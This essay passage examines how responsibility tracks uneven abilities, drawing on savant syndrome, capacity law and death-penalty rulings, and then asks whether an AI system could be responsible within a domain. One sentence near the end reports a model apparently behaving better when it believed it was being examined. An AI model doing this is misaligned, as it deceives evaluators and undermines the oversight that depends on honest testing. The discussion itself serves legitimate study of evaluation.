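The system with the higher average can still be the better choice. Where errors occur hardly matters if they do little harm, or if a program catches them automatically, as Lean does with faulty proofs. The scan-blind system also loses its advantage if its failures aren't confined to scans, or if nobody can recognise the risky contracts in advance. The clustered errors in Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, suggest that leading models have consistent weak spots, but knowing about a weak spot helps only if the company can describe it well enough to send the affected work elsewhere.

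Such a routing rule can also stop working when the model changes. Suppose the company replaces the scan-blind system with the erratic one, because 96% is better than 90%, but still sends only the scanned contracts to the lawyer. About 18 of the other 450 contracts will go out with errors, where before there were none.

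## How people with uneven abilities are held responsible

If an AI system does some work badly, a company can send that work elsewhere. People with uneven abilities have to live their whole lives, including the parts they handle badly. Long before anyone asked whether an AI system could be responsible, courts had to decide which choices these people may make for themselves and how much blame they deserve when they do wrong.

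### Exceptional skill alongside serious limits

*Brain development of a school-aged boy with autism spectrum condition*, a case report, describes an eight-year-old who could multiply three- and four-digit numbers within 20 seconds and tell the time from the sun's position to within two minutes. He also had an intellectual disability, and his language was at the level of a child between three and a half and five. If an adult with the same profile needed an operation, the surgeon could not tell from his arithmetic whether he could follow an explanation of the risks.

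In savant syndrome, a person with a serious developmental or mental disability has a remarkable skill that contrasts sharply with their general functioning. The skill is usually in art, music, mathematics, mechanical or spatial tasks, or naming the weekday of a given date. *The savant syndrome* (2009), a review of the condition, estimates that up to one in ten autistic people have such skills. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) found in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* that parents of 63% of 254 autistic people reported at least one skill above both the person's general level and the level expected for their age. Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of a special skill. Only a few "prodigious" savants, such as the artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws detailed cityscapes from memory, outperform the general population, according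 to *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*.

People's abilities usually correlate, but savant syndrome is an exception. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* notes that even the exceptional memory that accompanies a savant's skill is usually limited to the area of that skill.

Researchers disagree about how much savants understand of what they do. *Explaining and inducing savant skills* describes their recall of meaningless detail as "memory without understanding". *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* argues that calendar calculators grasp the rules behind the dates. Some can list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can name the weekday of 31 July 1914, which would be hard to do from a memorised table of dates. But even if this is real understanding, it is limited to calendars. Neither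 the skill nor the person's disability shows whether they can weigh up whether to have an operation, so somebody has to assess that separately.

### Capacity for one decision at a time

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs how to assess whether a person has the capacity to make a decision. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court explained the Act by comparing three approaches. Under an outcome approach, people lack capacity if they make a choice that the assessor thinks foolish. Under a status approach, they lack it because they belong to a category, such as people under 18 or people with a certain diagnosis. Parliament broadly chose the third, a functional approach, in which the assessor examines how the person makes the particular decision.

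Under section 3 of the Act, a person is unable to make a decision if they are unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

Under this rule, a person's weakest ability decides the result, so an extraordinary memory can't make up for an inability to weigh what they remember. The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

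The required level of ability is not high. Assessors must presume that a person has capacity, and anyone who claims otherwise must prove it on the balance of probabilities. A person can have capacity even if they need simple language or pictures to understand the information, and they need to retain it only long enough to decide. Others must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before treating them as unable to. An unwise choice is not enough to show incapacity.

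Mental capacity is specific to a decision and a time. The mental health charity Mind's guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, gives the example of someone who can make simpler decisions but may be unable to make a complicated one, such as whether to move into a care home. Someone whose confusion comes and goes may be able to make a decision on Monday but not on Tuesday.

JB, an autistic man with brain damage, wanted sexual relationships. He understood the physical facts of sex, as well as pregnancy, infection and his own right to refuse, but he did not understand that a woman could withdraw her consent after sex had begun. The Supreme Court held that the relevant information includes the other person's ability to consent and her continuing consent, so JB's good understanding of everything else could not make up for this gap.

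Assessing a person's capacity one decision at a time can lead to conflicting conclusions. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Sex, social media and ‘silos’* describes the 2019 case of B, a 31-year-old woman who was considering moving in with a man called Mr C. The first judge found that she could decide where to live but lacked capacity for other, overlapping decisions. The local authority objected that this made it practically impossible to care for her. The Court of Appeal agreed that the judge had treated the decisions as separate "silos" and reached conclusions that conflicted. Choosing a home is partly choosing company and care, so a person who can't understand those consequences may not understand the choice of home either.

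People with capacity are responsible for their decisions. In the JB judgment, the Supreme Court said that they have the right to make unwise decisions and "to suffer the consequences". But a finding that someone lacks capacity under the Act does not in itself protect them from criminal charges, since the court listed prosecution among the risks JB faced if he acted on his misunderstanding. Criminal courts instead consider what the person did and their state of mind.

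### Intellectual disability and the death penalty

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disabilities is cruel and unusual punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning. Retribution should match a defendant's culpability, which impaired intellect reduces, and the threat of execution is less likely to deter people who are less able to control themselves. States may still convict and imprison people with intellectual disabilities, so the ruling treats responsibility as a matter of degree.

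Courts after Atkins have generally looked for three things: intellectual functioning significantly below average, significant limits in everyday skills such as communication and self-care, and onset before adulthood. Many states required an IQ of 70 or below to show the first. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2% of people score that low.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014) the court rejected a rigid version of this cut-off. Freddie Lee Hall had scores between 71 and 80, and Florida's courts had refused to consider any other evidence because none was 70 or below. A person who takes an IQ test repeatedly will get different scores, and the standard error of measurement estimates how far those scores typically stray from the person's long-run average. With a standard error of 3, a score of 72 has a roughly 95% interval of 66 to 78, which is two standard errors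 either side. The court held that states must take this error into account and let defendants like Hall present evidence about their everyday functioning.

*Moore v. Texas* (2017) concerned how much a person's strengths should count in deciding whether he is intellectually disabled. The Texas court had stressed that Bobby James Moore survived on the streets, mowed lawns and played pool for money. But at 13 he had not understood the days of the week or the seasons, and he could barely tell the time. The Supreme Court held that Texas had put too much weight on his strengths, because clinicians diagnose intellectual disability from deficits, which strengths in other areas do not cancel. When Texas again found that Moore was not disabled, the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2019 for largely the same error.

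Neither ruling settled what to do with several differing scores. Joseph Clifton Smith, who was convicted of a 1997 murder in Alabama, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. How close he comes to the cut-off depends on how one combines them:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Lowest score | 72 |
| Lowest score minus one standard error | 69 |

A further option is a composite score, which reflects how rare it is to do that badly on all the tests together. For n tests with an average correlation of r between them, it is

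composite = 100 + Σ(score − 100) / √(n + n(n − 1)r).

Smith's five scores fall short of 100 by a total of 127 points. If the tests correlate at 0.8, his composite is about 72.3, which is lower than the average of his five scores because few people do poorly on five different tests. At a correlation of 0.6, it is about 69.2. No expert in the case calculated a composite, and the result would have depended on the correlations they used.

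Smith's profile was uneven in other ways. PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* reports that at the time of the crime he did math at a kindergarten level and read at a fourth-grade level. A later test put his reading at an eleventh-grade level. Alabama's expert thought the scatter among his subscores pointed to a learning disability instead of an intellectual one. Smith's experts weighed the same scores alongside his schoolwork and everyday functioning and concluded that he had an intellectual disability. The trial judge called it a close case and found for Smith.

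In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court left that finding in place without ruling on the method. On 21 May it dismissed Alabama's appeal, saying it should not have agreed to hear the case. In a concurrence, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the parties accepted that no single formula was required, and defended weighing the scores alongside other evidence. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito called it "flagrantly unsound" to rely on the bottom of the lowest score's error range, since a person's true score is more likely to be near the middle of a range than at its edge.

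Alito is right about that statistical point, but the composite calculation shows that several scores just above 70 are weaker evidence of a true score above 70 than their average suggests. Without a rule, courts may reach different outcomes for similar defendants. A month later the court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño in Texas, although experts for both sides had found him ineligible for execution, as Totenberg (2026) reports in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*.

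Unlike the Mental Capacity Act, the Atkins rule takes a status approach. Once a court finds that a defendant has an intellectual disability, he is exempt from execution however well he understood the particular crime. Before 2002, juries weighed the disability case by case. The Supreme Court replaced this with a rule for the whole group, partly because it thought the risk of wrongly executing someone was too great. The rule therefore doesn't depend on everyone in the group being equally to blame.

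### Licences and scope of practice

Licences deal with uneven ability in advance by permitting some tasks and not others. A dentist may extract teeth but may not remove an appendix, and an ordinary car licence doesn't cover heavy lorries. The tasks a professional is licensed to do are called a scope of practice. Licensing bodies usually rely on relevant training, examinations and supervised work, and they don't accept excellence in one field as proof of competence in another.

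A licence gives authority, which is different from ability. A retired surgeon may still operate superbly but has no right to do so. A licensed physiotherapist may have the right to treat an injury she has never seen but be wrong to try. Professional codes therefore often require members to stay within their own competence as well as their profession's legal limits. Someone who accepts a task beyond their ability and fails may deserve little blame for the failure but a good deal for accepting the task.

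Civil courts make little allowance for a lack of ability. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, although Lord Denning accepted that she might not be morally at fault. The court was deciding who should pay, and an injured person needs compensation whether or not the driver did her best.

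People who know their limits can meet a demanding standard by getting help. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a monitoring tube into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. The Court of Appeal refused to lower the standard to allow for his inexperience. It found that he had met the standard by asking a senior colleague to check his work, but that the colleague had failed to meet it by missing the error. The House of Lords later ordered a retrial on whether the error had caused the baby's injury.

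### Responding to reasons

Philosophers have tried to say which abilities make it fitting to blame someone. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. Examples of such processes, whether or not they meet these conditions, are ordinary deliberation and an irresistible urge. A process becomes a person's own when they come to see themselves as the source of what it does and as a fair target of praise and blame for it.

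Responding to reasons requires both receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to follow an understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons. Someone who sees that €1,000 is too much for a ticket but thinks €2,000 is fine doesn't understand price as a reason. They require much less reactivity. The same process only has to lead the person, in some possible situation, to act on a good reason to do otherwise.

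Under the theory, responsibility depends on the process behind an action, so the same person can be responsible for one thing and not for another. A man with a compulsion to wash his hands may not be responsible for the washing, but he is responsible for a lie he told after careful thought.

Alfred Mele objected that Fischer and Ravizza's standard for reactivity is too low. He imagined a man with such severe agoraphobia that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would leave the house if it were on fire. The man is reactive by their standard, since there is one reason he would act on. Yet it seems harsh to blame him as we would blame a father who couldn't be bothered to go.

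### Degrees of responsibility

In *Reasons-Responsiveness and Degrees of Responsibility* (2013), D. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson argue that people are more or less responsible depending on how well they can recognise reasons and act on them. To judge the second ability, called reactivity, we ask how different the situation would have to be before the person acted on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. By this test, the agoraphobic father is much less responsible than the lazy one, though perhaps not wholly excused. The lazy father would have gone if his wife had insisted, but the agoraphobic father would have gone only if there had been a fire.

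In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016), Dana Nelkin argues that people deserve less blame for failing to do right when doing right was harder for them, and more praise for succeeding. An act can be hard because of the effort it takes or what the person must sacrifice. Her view fits uneven abilities well, because the same act can be easy for one person and exhausting for another. But it needs some limit, since a cruel man may find kindness very hard and we don't usually blame him less for that. A defender of the view could count only the obstacles that remain when someone really wants to do right.

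In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas argues that the abilities people need to be morally responsible vary with their circumstances. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students walked past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. For Vargas, results like this raise the possibility that a setting can weaken people's ability to notice or act on moral reasons. The experiment alone can't show that the hurried students were less able to help, because they may have put being on time first.

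In *Moral Responsibility and Mental Illness* (2018), Matt King and Joshua May are similarly cautious about diagnoses. They reject the common assumption that mental illness nearly always reduces responsibility. Disorders affect people in very different ways, and one person's symptoms may bear on some actions but not others. Severe depression might excuse someone for forgetting a friend's birthday but not for stealing from the friend. King and May would therefore ask how the illness affected the particular action, much as an assessor under the Mental Capacity Act asks about a particular decision.

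### Whether responsibility needs a general threshold

The opposing view is that a person must be a responsible agent in general before they can be responsible for a particular act. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson distinguished pleas that excuse an act, such as "he didn't know", from pleas that exempt the person, such as "he's only a child". The second kind changes how we relate to the whole person. Michael S. Moore similarly argued in *Law and Psychiatry* (1984) that the law excuses the insane because, like young children, they are not rational enough to be moral agents. On his view, it is therefore a mistake to look for the particular knowledge or control they lacked.

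A four-year-old illustrates the appeal of this view. She may know that hitting hurts, but we don't hold her responsible for it as we would an adult, because she can't yet combine that knowledge with what she knows about promises, fairness and the future. If moral judgement depends on combining reasons from all parts of life, as this suggests, nobody can assess it one subject at a time. The case of B is a legal example of the same difficulty.

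Defenders of the narrower approach can reply that we hold children responsible for some things before others. Parents blame a seven-year-old for snatching a toy but not for failing to foresee a fire. Fixed ages and cut-offs are partly a convenience, since courts can't examine every voter or driver, and *Atkins* shows that they can also guard against terrible errors. Neither purpose requires responsibility for everything to begin at once. A general threshold also reveals too little about the people who pass it. JB could probably have been blamed for many things he did, but that would not have settled what he understood about consent.

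The two views can be combined. Some abilities, such as weighing consequences and controlling one's actions, are necessary for responsibility in any area, so a person who lacks them altogether isn't responsible in any. People who have them may still be more responsible in some areas than in others. It is harder to agree on where an area ends. Suppose a hospital asks a gifted calendar calculator to plan its nurses' shifts. He gets every date right, but he puts one nurse on duty for 30 hours because the numbers fit. He is responsible for that choice only if he can see that exhaustion is a danger to the nurse and her patients, and his skill with dates doesn't show whether he can.

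## Whether an AI system could be responsible within a domain

Suppose the hospital gives the job of planning shifts to an AI system instead of the calendar calculator. If a person can be responsible for some decisions and not for others, the same might be true of a system with uneven abilities. The argument has four steps:

1. Whether someone is responsible for a decision depends on their capacities, such as the capacity to recognise and weigh the reasons that bear on it.
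2. These capacities come in degrees and vary from one domain to another.
3. Graded tests can measure them.
4. So an AI system that did well enough on such tests in one domain could be responsible for its decisions there.

The conclusion would turn an old philosophical question into one that evaluators could work on. It doesn't imply that any current system would pass, or that a system that passed for shift planning would be responsible for anything else.

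But the first step is ambiguous. It may mean that the capacities are necessary for responsibility, which few people deny. The conclusion follows only if they are also sufficient, whether a person or a machine has them, and most opponents of the argument deny this. The second and third steps also have problems.

### Skill at a task and the reasons that bear on it

A scheduling program could easily be superhuman at finding the roster with the fewest gaps and the least overtime, perhaps by comparing millions of rosters in a minute. If nobody has given it a limit on hours, it may still put a nurse on duty for 30 hours in a row. A 12-hour limit would prevent this, but obeying the limit doesn't show that the program recognises exhaustion as a danger. Whether it does would become clearer in cases the limit wasn't written for. After a train crash, a 14-hour shift may be justified, while 8 hours may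 be too many for a nurse just back from surgery.

Many of the relevant reasons have little to do with scheduling. It is unfair to give the newest nurses every Christmas shift, and a manager may have promised someone the day of her daughter's wedding off. A planner who can't appreciate these reasons will sometimes treat people badly, even if the roster is good by scheduling standards. This is a problem for the second step, because although responsibility may well vary by domain, shift planning is a domain of skill, and the moral reasons that bear on it come from every part of life. The Court of Appeal found something similar in the case of B, whose choice of a home was partly a choice of company and care.

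Some abilities help with both the task and its moral side. A planner who understands other minds will be better at guessing which nurses are close to quitting. But knowing that something will hurt a person is different from treating this as a reason not to do it. A swindler also needs to understand other minds, and he uses that ability to find people he can frighten.

### Testing for moral competence

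*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral competence, the ability to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and reach suitable judgements, from moral agency, the ability to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. The third step of the argument is about measuring competence, and the fourth moves from competence to agency.

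By some accounts, AI systems already reason well about ethics. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by a philosopher who builds tests of this ability, concludes that they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper on responsibility and mental illness, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to the reasoning in the New York Times's ethics column. He warns that a system can perform well without understanding.

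May co-wrote a roadmap for better tests that Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They identify three difficulties. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a model may have learned from the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer may be only a copy. They therefore want new questions designed to defeat pattern-matching, such as a case of artificial insemination that scrambles family relationships.

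The second difficulty, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations interact and only some of them matter. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap proposes questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model should change its answer only when a relevant part changes. It should also give the same answer in every format. UAB Reporter notes that models have given opposite answers to identical questions when asked to choose from a list and when asked to reply briefly in their own words.

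The third difficulty is pluralism, which the two summaries of the roadmap describe differently. UAB Reporter describes it as the variation of moral norms across domains and cultures, which may require an international effort to write tests for each culture. Freire and colleagues describe it as a model's capacity to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, with no stable view of its own. Variation in norms makes it hard to say which answers are right. A model without a stable view raises a separate problem, because it is doubtful that there is a single judge to test.

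Some of this work has begun. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier tests for pointing out the morally relevant features and then marking only the verdict. They tested five abilities, from spotting the relevant features to recognising that information is missing. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the 2025 models did better than ordinary people on standard short cases, but several did worse when irrelevant detail hid the features that mattered. A real roster request looks more like the cases with irrelevant detail.

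Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoid deciding which answers are right. They gave nine leading models three dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. In one, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that will stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The researchers looked for four properties:

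- stability: rewording the case doesn't change the decision
- monotonicity: as the harm grows, the decision may change once but doesn't swing back and forth
- decisiveness: the model doesn't decide as if by tossing a coin
- Pareto viability: when everyone affected and everyone in authority favours one option, the model takes it

To measure stability, they wrote each case in five ways and ran each version 100 times. Suppose a model enters the code in 90, 85, 95, 10 and 20 runs of the five versions. The average is 60%, and chance alone would give the five results a standard deviation of about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Their standard deviation is 41 points, so nearly all of the spread comes from the wording. In the real experiment, rewording shifted a model's rate by as much as 99 points while the stakes stayed the same. No model was coherent across all three dilemmas, and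 doing well on one did not predict doing well on another.

That last finding supports the claim that moral competence varies by domain, but it also makes certifying a system for a whole domain look risky. If success with a chemical leak doesn't carry over to selling upgrades to a confused customer, it may not carry over to a different kind of leak either. Libert and colleagues conclude that current models aren't yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Three dilemmas with two options each, and no human results for comparison, are too little evidence for that conclusion. The comparison matters because people are inconsistent too, as the hurried seminary students showed.

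Passing the test would also show less than failing it. In the chemical case, a short program that enters the code if and only if a manager approves would have all four properties, even though it would contain no information about poison or schools. Libert and colleagues accept this limit, since they call their properties a floor and not a target.

Tests that go beyond the minimum need a judge to assess the answers. Using a language model as the judge creates what *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls a bootstrapping problem, because the judge would need the competence being tested. The paper's solution is to check whether a model identifies the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. *Position* (2026) adds that most tests examine what models value but neglect whether they can work out what those values require in practice. For example,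 a roster system might rank patients' safety first and still fail to infer that safety rules out a 30-hour shift.

### Four conditions and a verdict

Even a good test of competence covers only part of what many philosophers require. The Moral Responsibility Test, a flowchart that four philosophers published in 2022, takes its conditions from Aristotle and later work. An entity is morally responsible for an action only if it meets all four:

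- causality: it can initiate actions, so that what happens begins with it
- freedom: nobody is coercing it in the particular situation
- knowledge: it is aware of the relevant circumstances, or is itself at fault for being unaware, as a drunk person may be
- deliberation: it considers what to do and decides

The designers applied the test to artificial moral advisors, AI systems that help people make ethical decisions, and concluded that these systems cannot be morally responsible. The designers think that even much more autonomous machines would fail the test. They also deny that people can hand their responsibility over to an advisor. If an advisor points out something the user had missed, the user knows more and may therefore be more responsible.

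The flowchart works like weakest-link scoring, so a system with superhuman knowledge fails if it doesn't deliberate. Evaluators can measure knowledge fairly directly. Deliberation is harder to measure because philosophers disagree about whether current models deliberate or only imitate deliberation when they write out options and compare them before answering.

### Whether a language model chooses anything

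List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that free will requires a system to be an agent with goals and beliefs, to have alternatives to choose from, and to act as it does because of its goals and beliefs. We test for these conditions by asking whether we need to assume them to explain the system's behaviour. A chess computer fails this test because a mechanical rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play equally well. If we can explain an AI system's nursing roster only by saying that the system wanted to cover the night shift and believed that one nurse was free, we have good evidence that it chose that roster.

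List argues that an AI system can have real alternatives at the level of its goals and beliefs, even though its circuits can only do what their previous state dictates. His reason is that many different circuit states correspond to the same goals and beliefs, so someone who knows only the goals and beliefs can't deduce a single outcome. He says the same about people and their brain cells.

On List's view, free will comes in degrees and doesn't require consciousness. Responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes the capacity for moral thinking. Great apes probably have free will in List's sense but largely lack this capacity, and he suggests only that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for responsibility. His account supports much of the domain argument, but the argument still has to show that an AI system could have moral agency.

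Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models can be responsible even within a domain. He argues that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own, which requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22 °C is about the temperature only for the people who read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake as a person would by believing it. Keshet thinks a language model's sentences are like the reading. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software then draws one. On his view, if the roster system gives a nurse Monday off in seven runs out of ten, it has produced different draws from the same calculation rather than considering her request ten times and refusing it three times.

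Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but that is no objection to List, who agrees. A man who always orders a soft drink still chooses it, even though his order is predictable. Earlier claims of AI agency didn't depend on randomness either. *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) argued from models' answers to dilemmas that the models had a limited form of free will, and its experiment ran with random sampling switched off.

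The main disagreement is about whether a complete description of the calculation leaves room for reasons. Keshet thinks it doesn't, but a complete description of a brain wouldn't mention reasons either, so he has to show why the two cases differ. He relies partly on the claim that models are trained only to predict text, with no sampling involved. That is out of date for models trained with reinforcement learning, which generate their own attempts and change according to the results, though this doesn't show that such models commit themselves to anything. Keshet has a better argument about ownership, which is that a person can later recognise that she broke a promise and that the fault was hers, while a system that keeps nothing between sessions can't, whatever it writes about promises during one.

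### Judging agents by what they do

Other philosophers think it is a mistake to look for inner states. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a "mind-less morality", which Behdadi and Munthe (2020) summarise in three conditions in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*. An agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an immediate outside cause, and can adapt how it changes state in response to experience. On this view, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or harm.

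The case for this view is that we can't directly access other people's minds and recognise them as moral agents from what they say and do, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. But Floridi and Sanders hold that an artificial agent can be a source of evil, and that people may censure, modify or remove it, without it being a fitting target of blame. The domain argument needs a stronger conclusion than this.

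Gogoshin (2021) argues in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that praise and blame train people to behave well by making approval pleasant and disapproval painful. On this account, people praise and blame each other based on whether they follow moral rules, because they can't observe each other's reasons. Gogoshin concludes that a robot that reliably followed the rules would meet the standard people actually apply to each other, and that a higher standard would exclude many people.

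Gogoshin's account fits some everyday practice, but it doesn't explain excuses well. If a friend misses your wedding, you blame him less if he was in hospital than if he was at a football match, though he was absent either way. In law, too, an assessor of mental capacity examines how a person reaches a decision, not only how they behave. We can only infer other people's reasons, but we change our minds when we find we were wrong.

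### Responsibility as a place in a practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that both sides look for responsibility in the wrong place. Making a commitment means taking part in a practice in which others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions, and withdraw their trust. Only the human side of a conversation with a language model takes part in this practice. People decide whether the output is correct and answer for using it, and better models wouldn't change that.

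Fenoglio holds that no benchmark could show that an AI system has the standing to be responsible. Similarly, an onlooker at a chess match may see a winning move that both players have missed, but she can't play it because she isn't one of the players, and no test of her chess could make her one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a system that standing.

The view explains why someone can have ability without authority, as a retired surgeon does. It is less helpful about whom we should admit to the practice. We give children more responsibility as they become able to handle it, so ability is at least a reason for granting standing, and tests could provide evidence of that ability.

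Behdadi and Munthe would start from that decision. They find the debate over the conditions for moral agency confused and of little practical use, and propose asking how and to what extent AI systems should take part in practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents. The hospital could then consider each practice separately. It might let the roster system object to an instruction and require the system to give reasons, but not let anyone name it as the culprit in an accident report.

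They also suggest that, as a precaution, it is better to mistakenly treat some things as moral agents than to exclude real ones. The downside depends on what treating a system as a moral agent involves. Listening to a roster system's objections takes little effort, but if the hospital blames the system for a 30-hour shift, the manager who approved the roster may escape blame.

### Which disputes a test could move

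| Dispute | Results that would bear on it | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a system recognises and weighs moral reasons | Judgements on new cases that change only when something relevant does | Whether it cares about those reasons, and whether it must |
| Whether it has free will in List's sense | Evidence that stable goals and beliefs explain its behaviour | Whether it is also a moral agent |
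| Whether its words mean anything to it, as Keshet requires | Little, because his objection applies to anything a language model writes | Nearly everything |
| Whether it has standing, as Fenoglio requires | None directly | Whether institutions should grant it |
| How people should include it, as Behdadi and Munthe ask | How it responds to questions, criticism and correction | What the practice is for |

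A failed test would be more conclusive about responsibility than a passed one. If recognising moral reasons is necessary for responsibility, a system that can't recognise them in a domain isn't responsible there. Keshet and List could both accept that result, though Gogoshin would still count the system as responsible if it reliably followed the moral rules. Passing would remove only one objection to calling the system responsible, and evaluators would still need to rule out the ordinary causes of a misleading score. Moral tests are especially vulnerable to a model that behaves better when it believes someone is examining its conduct, as Claude Fable 5.2 appeared to do in one small experiment.

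The domain argument currently fails at the third step because no existing test can establish moral competence. Better tests might fix this, but they couldn't show that the capacities in the first step are sufficient for responsibility, since that depends on what responsibility is.

### Holding a system to account

Suppose the roster system does put a nurse on duty for 30 hours, and near the end she gives a patient ten times the right dose. Accountability would normally require somebody to explain what happened, compensate the patient, accept a penalty, apologise and make sure it doesn't happen again.

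The system could produce an explanation, but even a fluent one may not describe what led to the roster. It could also produce an apology, but an apology has value because the person giving it regrets the harm and has something to lose. The system can't pay compensation because it owns nothing, and if its developer set up a compensation fund in its name, the money would come from the developer.

Whether a penalty makes sense depends on what penalties are for. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* distinguishes responsibility based on merit, where blame is appropriate only if the agent deserves it, from responsibility based on consequences, where blame is appropriate if it is likely to improve the agent's behaviour. Responsibility based on merit hardly applies to a system that can't suffer. Responsibility based on consequences is more promising, but blame would have to change the system, and reprimanding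 a fixed model has no effect once the session ends. It is also unclear whom to blame when hundreds of hospitals run copies of the same model and the developer replaces it within months.

Gogoshin suggests other forms of accountability for agents that are insensitive to blame, including some people. For the roster system, these might be retraining, closer supervision or the loss of permission to plan shifts, much as a regulator suspends a licence. Such measures would protect future patients, but hospitals do the same with a faulty infusion pump without considering the pump accountable.

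The comparison would fit less well if the system could learn from criticism as a person does. After being told about the overdose, it might stop planning 30-hour shifts, identify that its on-call rota also exhausts people, and report this without being asked. Evaluators could test whether it does this, and whether it still does a month later. A system that passed would be taking part in the forward-looking part of accountability. The patient would still be owed money and an apology, which would have to come from people.

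## What known strengths and weaknesses require of developers, deployers and users

When an AI system's mistake harms somebody, which people should pay and apologise depends partly on what each of them knew. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. We would excuse John if he had no way of knowing what the button did, but not if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button.

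The example illustrates the knowledge condition, which says that a person is to blame for a harm only if they foresaw it or should have foreseen it. Developers, deployers and users of uneven systems are often in John's position. They have some control over what happens, but they may not know that a system which writes excellent contracts can't reliably read a table.

### When ignorance is an excuse

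Philosophers disagree about when somebody should have foreseen a harm. Holly Smith calls John's failure to read the booklet a benighting act, meaning one that leaves a person ignorant of a danger. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen hold that he is to blame for the results only if he knowingly did wrong at some point, for instance by skipping the booklet when he knew he ought to read it. Few careless people meet that condition. William FitzPatrick thinks John is to blame if we could reasonably have expected him to read the booklet and he didn't because of a fault such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) uses the name attributionism for another view, that ignorance is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern.

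Zimmerman and Rosen's view is especially hard to accept when applied to companies. On their view, a developer that never wondered whether its system could read scanned tables would be blameless for the misreadings, so developers could avoid blame by not wondering. On FitzPatrick's view, they could not, because a lack of curiosity about a product that thousands of people rely on is itself a fault.

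What people can reasonably foresee also changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. In 1990 Batya Friedman asked whether he was really negligent, given how little experience anyone had of worms, an excuse nobody could use today.

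### How much testing is enough

A test that reveals a weakness makes later failures foreseeable for everyone who has seen the results. If nobody has run the test, we have to ask whether somebody should have. American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a company expects to draft 50 contracts a year from scanned price lists and guesses that the system will misread 2% of them, at €40,000 each. The expected loss is €40,000 a year. Trying the system on some old contracts might cost €2,000. The 2% is only a guess, but it would have to be 20 times too high before the test cost more than the expected loss.

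But a small test can miss a serious weakness. If errors are independent, a system that misreads one table in ten has a 4% chance of reading 30 tables without an error, while one that misreads one in a hundred has a 74% chance. A test needs about 300 tables to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the second system's errors.

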